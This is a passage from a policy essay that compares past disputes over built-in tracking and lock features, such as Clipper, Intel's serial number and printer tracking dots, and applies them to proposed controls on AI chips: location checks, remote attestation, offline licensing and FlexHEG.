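**Organized opponents.** The skill of the opponents can hardly explain the outcomes, since EFF took part in three of these disputes and each ended differently. It collected comments against Clipper, which the government abandoned. It decoded the printer dots, which stayed. It objected to California's kill-switch bill, and phone owners accepted the lock.

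Keurig changed course without facing comparable organized opposition. Timing may have helped Intel's opponents. Democracy Now! reported that the FTC settled its antitrust suit against Intel just as privacy groups were asking the agency to investigate the serial number. Intel had good reason to avoid another dispute with the FTC, though nobody at the company is on record as saying so. Organized opponents seem to matter most where customers cannot leave, as with Deere.

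**Early or late discovery.** The timing of discovery fits the table at least as well as any of the five factors. Opposition to Clipper, Intel's number and the Indian order began before the products went on sale, and the sponsors withdrew all three. The dots, the repair software and the app identifiers had been in use for years before opposition grew, and none was simply dropped. Apple replaced its identifier, Deere widened access to its tools, and the dots remained in use.

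Early protest is easier for a sponsor to satisfy because fewer customers, suppliers and officials depend on the feature by then. Keurig is the main exception. It had months of bad press before its launch, sold the machine anyway, and then kept the lock in a looser form. The effect of timing is also hard to separate from that of secrecy, because people cannot protest a feature before they learn about it.

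The three features backed by **an industry-wide agreement or law** are all still in use. Phone standards require an IMEI in every phone, printer makers agreed with central banks to make copies traceable, and the wireless industry jointly committed to phone locks before California passed its law on them. A company in such an arrangement has no rival to lose customers to, and campaigners have no single company to embarrass.

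India's order would also have covered every phone, and it failed. The difference seems to be whether manufacturers agreed. The industry helped write the IMEI standard, Japanese copier makers developed the tracing system themselves, and American carriers and phone makers first resisted the lock, then offered their own version. India gave manufacturers 90 days to comply. But agreement may partly reflect how little trouble a feature was likely to cause, since companies are more likely to agree to things that cost them little and that their customers will tolerate.

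**What the seller stood to lose.** Intel had almost nothing to lose by dropping the serial number if Microsoft was right that software companies had ignored it. The Register thought that the circuitry was already in the next processor and that Intel would probably just fill the number with zeros. Keurig earned most of its revenue from pods, and Deere's dealers sold the company's own parts with their repairs, so both companies gave up only what they had to. Nvidia kept its mining limiter until Ethereum mining ended.

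Taylor writes that companies seldom changed terms that affected their revenue, and gives the example of a video game whose publisher kept a clause on advertising. But a footnote to the same passage says there were four such cases and the company gave way in all of them. The footnote is probably a mistake, because the examples in the text are of terms that companies kept.

What a sponsor stood to lose does not fully explain two cases. Printer makers earned nothing from the tracking dots, so they must have kept them for another reason, most likely pressure from governments. The US government had a great deal to lose with Clipper, which was meant to preserve its ability to wiretap, but it had left the decision to telephone buyers. A sponsor's potential loss therefore matters mainly when the sponsor can keep the feature without anyone's consent.

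Hindsight can also distort estimates of what a company had at stake. Inferring from Intel's retreat that the company had little at stake, and then explaining the retreat by the low stakes, would be circular. Microsoft's remark is somewhat less affected by this problem because it describes what software companies had done before the decision, although it came out only afterwards. The estimates for Keurig and Deere are better still, because they rest on sales figures and company statements from before the outcome.

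### Limits of the comparison

Famous disputes take up too many of the twelve rows. Taylor had the same problem when his first search, of news websites, mostly found large events. He switched to a fuller search of Digg and Slashdot, two sites where readers shared technology stories. No similar archive exists for functions inside products.

The table omits two kinds of feature. The first is features that nobody has discovered. If there are many of these, secrecy protects features far better than the table suggests, because a hidden feature enters the table only after its secrecy has failed. The second is features that a company considered but dropped before announcing them. Intel's management committee turned down several security features along with the serial number, and the public knows about them only because an insider spoke to a reporter. Companies that remember the Pentium III may drop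 such ideas early, so past protests may have prevented more features than they forced companies to withdraw.

The twelve rows are also too few to separate factors that occur together. Control and opt-in overlap the most, but early discovery also tends to occur with openness, and industry-wide agreements remove buyer alternatives almost by definition. Most of the sponsors are large companies or governments, so the cases offer little evidence on whether small companies behave differently. They did in Taylor's sample, where companies above the average size gave way in 11 of 13 cases and smaller ones gave way only once.

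Knowing the outcomes may also have biased the answers, because a realistic alternative is easier to see for a product that failed than for one that sold widely. Readers who knew the products but not their outcomes could fill in the table more fairly, though such readers would be hard to find for an identifier as well known as the IMEI.

A sounder test would start from features instead of disputes. One place to begin is Intel's manual for software developers, which lists the server inventory number in a long table of registers that few people outside the industry have read. A researcher could list every function in the manual that identifies or restricts a processor, score each one on the five factors, and only then check which had caused complaints. That would show how often built-in features draw no complaints, which can't be learned from the famous cases alone.

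## What the record implies for proposed controls on AI chips

Nobody yet knows how most controls on AI chips will turn out, so they can be scored on the five factors before the outcomes influence the scores. Nvidia's location check is the furthest along. Three other proposals would do more than locate a chip. Remote attestation would have a chip sign a statement of what it is running. Offline licensing would slow or stop a chip unless someone renews its license. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would seal the chip together with a small unit that enforces agreed rules.

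### Remote attestation

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on identity for AI systems, describes three roles that internet engineers have defined for attestation: the attester (here the chip), the verifier who checks its statement, and the relying party who acts on the result. An exchange might go like this:

1. The chip holds a private key that its owner cannot read, and a register holds the matching public key.
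2. As the chip starts, its hardware computes a short code from the software it loads. Any change to the software changes the code.
3. As in a location check, the chip signs a random number from the verifier, this time together with the code.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the register, compares the code with that of approved software and tells the relying party the result.

Companies already use remote attestation for their own security. Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Nvidia's H100 also supports attestation, which lets a company that rents one check that the cloud provider cannot read its data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the H100 the most relevant existing chip for governing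 AI. It also says the feature does not work across several chips at once, but its source for this is older, and Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would remove that limit.

Regulators would want to know about whole training runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each chip attach a signed receipt to its results, stating how much computation went into them. Adding up the receipts would show that a company had trained a model with less computation than some limit, without revealing the exact amount. Receipts could also help to limit how much computation a company could have used in secret. If its chips could have performed 100 units of work in a month and the receipts account for 97, at most 3 units can have gone into a secret project.

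Attestation cannot show whether a chip's work was harmful. A chip searching for security flaws does much the same calculations whether its user means to repair the flaws or exploit them. Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists among its assumptions that the maker does not know the chips' signing keys, which a Chinese buyer who distrusts Nvidia would have little reason to believe.

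### Offline licensing

Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, described offline licensing in 2024 as a combination of licenses, a meter and a way of throttling the chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain how the parts would fit together:

1. A meter on the chip counts its work, for example in clock cycles, and subtracts it from an allowance.
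2. When the allowance runs low, the owner asks the license provider for more.
3. The provider signs a license stating the chip's identifier, the amount of work allowed and a license number.
4. The chip checks the signature, the identifier and the number. It rejects a forged license, one meant for another chip, or one it has already used.
5. If the owner supplies no valid license, the chip slows down or stops when the allowance runs out.

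Mobile networks block the phones on a list and serve the rest. Under offline licensing, by contrast, every chip stops working unless the provider keeps approving it. This addresses a problem that location checks do not solve, because a smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet. The owner controls what reaches the chip and could block an "off" command, so Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring license the only reliable way to turn a chip off remotely.

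A basic version of these controls might not need new chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that a firmware update could add licensing to existing chips with common security features within a year. It acknowledged that someone with physical access could attack the hardware.

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger version for future chips. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each control an essential function, such as addition, and each would require its own license. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Licensing them would also take a lot of administration. One of his calculations, for a million chips with 1,000 circuits each and two licenses per circuit per day, comes to two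 billion licenses a day. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, all the chips would stop working permanently, so he recommends keeping backups in several places.

Intel already sells licenses that unlock extra functions in some of its processors, under the name Intel On Demand. Requiring a license for the chip to work at all would be a much stricter control, but Intel's program shows that businesses will buy hardware with locked functions when they know the terms.

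### FlexHEG

FlexHEG would put an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor, which could see all the data and instructions going in and out. If somebody opened the enclosure, a circuit would wipe the secret keys and could also ruin the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. This circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

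The guarantee processor might only help the owner prove claims about the chip. It could also require a license or enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that exceeded a limit. Rules could change through firmware updates, and a chip could stop working if its owner went, say, three months without installing one. Anyone from the owner alone to a group of states acting together could set the rules.

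Petrie and colleagues also suggest baseline rules that would apply if a license or ruleset expired. These would let the owner keep running small clusters of chips, or models that authorities had approved. They compare the baseline rules to a bill of rights. The rules would limit what the authority could do to an owner, but a mistake in them would be hard to correct because the authority is not meant to be able to change them.

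Britain's research funding agency ARIA commissioned the FlexHEG papers. Nobody has built the full design, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEG modules conceptual. However, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that existing secure hardware already provides, or nearly provides, several of the functions. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider adding the rest through new chip designs, retrofitted hardware, firmware or ordinary software.

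### How the controls score

| Control | Status | What sponsors keep from buyers | Outsiders can use it | Opt-in | Stated purpose promises owners a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's location check | In use, soon compulsory for foreign neoclouds | Little? | Yes | No | No? |
| Remote attestation | Built for customers' security, not for regulators | Little | No? | Yes? | Yes |
| Offline licensing | Proposed for AI chips | Little | Yes | No | No? |
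| FlexHEG | Proposed | Little | Depends on who sets the rules | Depends on who sets the rules | Yes? |
| Remote kill switch | None known in an AI chip | Everything, if one exists | Yes | No | No |

The fifth factor, buyer alternatives, has no column because it depends more on the buyer than on the control. An American cloud company can design some of its own chips, a Chinese one can sometimes get Huawei's, and a neocloud in Malaysia can realistically do neither.

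Attestation looks most like Intel's inventory number for servers, which businesses accepted. In both cases, the owner decides whether to use the feature and gets something from it. That would change if a law required owners to send attestation statements to a regulator. Offline licensing resembles a kill switch, except that its sponsors would announce it. Owners might resent it more in practice, because a license needs constant renewal, while a kill switch does nothing until someone uses it.

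CNAS says operating licenses for chips do not require "back doors". This is correct if a back door has to be secret, but foreign critics would probably use the term for any function that the owner cannot turn off.

### What buyers would probably do

**American cloud firms** would probably accept attestation and take little interest in location checks. Many already use attestation for their own purposes, and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States and would let the firms vouch for their own chips abroad. They would almost certainly fight a licensing rule that applied at home, or a requirement for enclosures that react to tampering, because a fault could stop machines that earn money every hour. If each chip gave a false alarm once in ten years, a company with 100,000 chips would get about 27 a day.

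Foreign neoclouds would mostly comply, since their customers want Nvidia's chips. The closest precedent may be buyers who accept a phone that a lender can lock because they could not otherwise afford one. Several proposals rely on a similar bargain. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes tightening export rules only for chips without approved security features. A CNAS working paper (2024) likewise proposes exempting chips with such features from new restrictions. A neocloud would then face fewer restrictions in return for accepting the control. Without that bargain, it would have as little choice as Deere's farmers did, and complaints would probably start with the first mistaken shutdown.

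Foreign governments are the most likely to refuse such controls. China discouraged purchases of the H20 over a function that nobody has shown to exist, so it is unlikely to welcome one that Washington had announced. If chips needed renewable licenses to run, Washington could also stop those already in China by not renewing the licenses. It had no such power when it halted H20 exports in 2025, and the chips already in China kept running.

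Friendly governments would probably bargain over the controls. Foreign customers objected to Clipper because American agencies would hold the keys, and a government such as Malaysia's or France's could object to American control of chip licenses for the same reason. These governments might ask for a say in issuing licenses, or fund domestic chips in case the United States refused them licenses. Public protest would matter less than it did with Intel's serial number, because few voters will ever own one of these chips.

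### Where the earlier cases are a poor guide

High-end AI chips have few buyers, and those buyers are large and expert. According to O'Gara and colleagues, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips for data centers. The buyers employ engineers who can inspect firmware and record network traffic, so a secret function might not stay hidden as long as the printer dots did. But these companies negotiate in private and depend on Nvidia for their next delivery, so a lack of public protest would be even weaker evidence of their opinion than it was in the consumer cases.

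Most of the earlier products sat in homes or pockets, and people objected partly because the features might reveal what they did. A data center chip's location reveals little about any one person, though its records could expose a tenant's business. Inspectors can also visit data centers, so controls that depend on occasional inspection are more practical there than they would be for phones. But one chip serves many users, so a failed license could cut off a service for people who may never have heard of the control.

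AI chips are scarce, so buyers are less likely to switch suppliers than Keurig's customers were, but the shortage may end before the controls do. The controls also give governments that dislike them more reason to fund substitutes, and switching gets easier with each year those substitutes are produced. Unlike Clipper, which lost to alternatives that already existed, chip controls could succeed for five years and then lose to alternatives they had encouraged.

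A government trying to keep chips from a military rival would also tolerate a lot of bad publicity, whereas Intel could drop its processor serial number to protect its reputation. Printer tracking dots are the closest precedent, since governments wanted them and they stayed in use after the public learned of them. But printer owners lost nothing visible, while a company whose chips stop working loses revenue.

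In most of the older cases, a state either sponsored the control or was not involved. With AI chips, states sponsor the controls, object to them, buy chips and own companies that compete with the seller. Britain's dispute with Apple, in which Washington also took a side, is one of the few precedents.

Petrie and colleagues used a simple game theory model to ask when rival states would keep an agreement on AI. They suggest it would be stable if uncoordinated development carried at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a state that cheated had at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race, and winning was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. A rough calculation gives about the same result. If losing and catastrophe are both worth zero, the expected value of cheating is 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. The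 result depends on governments believing in the risk. A state that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent would value cheating at about 1.11 and so have a reason to cheat.

### Owners who want to evade

Owner control helped make phone locks acceptable, but it would defeat the purpose of an export control. A phone's owner and the lock's sponsor both want to stop thieves, whereas the owner of a smuggled chip is the person the sponsor wants to stop. Fortune (2026) described a Florida case in which prosecutors alleged that two men had set up a fake realty company in Tampa as a front for shipping Nvidia chips to China. Smugglers would not turn on an optional location check, and would turn off any check they could.

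The problem is also technical. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security usually protects the user from attackers, whereas with these controls the user may be the attacker and has the chip in a laboratory. CNAS distinguishes owners who would spend little on an attack, those who would spend heavily but fear being caught, and those who do not care whether they are caught. It estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. Miners got around Nvidia's mining limiter, which shows how hard it can be to restrict what owners do with their chips.

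The features most likely to win acceptance are therefore the least able to restrain a determined owner. Attestation partly avoids this problem because honest owners have a reason to use it. If nearly every neocloud could prove where its chips were and what they were running, the few that refused would stand out, and inspectors could visit them first. This works only if almost all neoclouds take part and the countries where the chips are located cooperate with inspections.

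FlexHEG offers another compromise, which its designers call a binding commitment. An owner would opt in to a rule for a fixed period and could not remove it until the period ended. This would suit two rival companies or states that wanted to reassure each other, but it would not catch the owner of a front company, who would never opt in.

For that owner, only a compulsory feature that someone else controls could work. Those who have replied to the objection accept this and try to make outside control easier to trust.

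### Making outside control easier to trust

One of the main complaints against Clipper was that its cipher was secret. FlexHEG's designers want the guarantee processor to be fully open source and suggest starting from OpenTitan and Caliptra, two security modules with public designs. Chip makers may resist because publishing could expose trade secrets or help attackers, so O'Gara and colleagues would publish only the design of the control. Even an open design doesn't prove that a particular chip matches it.

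**Outside audits.** Petrie suggests taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips to check them against the design, which might have helped with the H20. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current chips. Auditors would have to repeat their checks after each firmware update.

**Shared control.** *Resourced Authority* (2026) observes that whoever holds the key that signs licenses holds the real authority. Clipper split each key between two agencies, but both belonged to the US government. A license could instead need signatures from several countries. If five governments held keys and any three could issue a license, three would have to conspire to license a cheat, and three would have to refuse to shut down an honest owner. Requiring all five signatures would let any one government stop every chip, and requiring only one would let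 any government exempt anyone it favored. Three out of five looks like the best choice, but the United States would have to give up sole control of its own export rule, which seems unlikely while the purpose is to keep chips from a rival.

**Narrow data collection.** A chip could report only that it is in a permitted region. Petrie and colleagues describe a chip that measures its own distance from a trusted server without identifying itself, or that delays its replies so the measurement is just precise enough to confirm the region. Receipts could likewise show the regulator a total but no details of the training run. Narrow collection is the most convincing reply to objections because the sponsor gives up little. An export officer does not need to know what a chip in Singapore is calculating. Nvidia's location check also uses readings from the server that houses the chip, so it already collects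 more than a minimal design would.

O'Gara and colleagues want laws to define who may see monitoring data and what officials may do with it, with review by courts. They would monitor only the hardware that poses the greatest risks. California's phone law, which requires a judge's order, is a modest precedent. No such law covered the printer dots, and police used them to investigate more than forged banknotes.

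Controls on AI chips are particularly at risk of being put to new uses later because flexibility is part of their appeal. CNAS argues that governments could require the security features now and leave them unused until a new threat appeared. A buyer could read this as an announcement of function creep. The June text of the Chip Security Act does not require any mechanism that might hinder a chip, which seems to exclude offline licensing, but a later Congress could change that.

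Technical limits on future rules would be more reassuring than a promise. FlexHEG's original concept included them, but Petrie and colleagues think they are probably not feasible in early versions, because a "kill switch" would be hard to define precisely enough for firmware to reject every update that contained one. They conclude that the best way to keep chips from reporting on their owners is probably to use FlexHEG only for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and to leave out forced updates. Owners might well accept that version, but it could not stop a smuggler from using a chip.
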